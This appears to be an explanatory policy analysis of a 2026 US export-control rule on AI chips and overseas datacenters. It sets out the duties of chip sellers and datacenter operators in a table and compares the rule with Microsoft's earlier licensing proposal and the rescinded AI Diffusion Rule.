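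The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's datacenter revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the rule would not affect total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders for advanced chips. Jefferies could be right about lost sales to the affected customers and Kress about total revenue if other buyers take the chips. Kress had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but her answer fits the shortage of chips in 2026.

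China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. The rule places a new burden on the hyperscalers but also gives them an advantage over local rivals in five countries. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the way BIS adds up linked datacenters to be key issues.

### Which duties, and for whom

The rule creates three of the four gatekeeper duties for datacenters abroad, but spreads them unevenly.

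| Duty | Seller of chips or servers | Operator of a datacenter abroad | Operator of a datacenter in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify customers | Must obtain the datacenter's customer checks | Must in practice identify customers and their owners to keep buying chips | None |
| Report customers | Monthly reports on exempt sales in the five countries | No general duty | None |
| Refuse customers | May not knowingly supply a prohibited use without a license | May not exceed the limit for covered companies without a license | None |
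| Hold a license | Export license for controlled sales | Authorization to serve covered companies above the limit | None |

Reporting is the weakest of these duties. The monthly reports track chips and their recipients, but BIS does not regularly receive a list of who rents the chips. If a datacenter keeps its Chinese customers just below the limit, BIS may learn about them only by requesting a seller's records.

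The authorization is also much narrower than the datacenter license Microsoft proposed in 2023. An operator needs it only to serve certain customers, and the rule sets no general standards for guards, audits or the protection of model weights. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, including its validated status for datacenters and its controls on weights. Microsoft had asked the administration to drop the limits on chip numbers but keep the security standards. BIS dropped both and instead limited how much computing power Chinese companies may rent.
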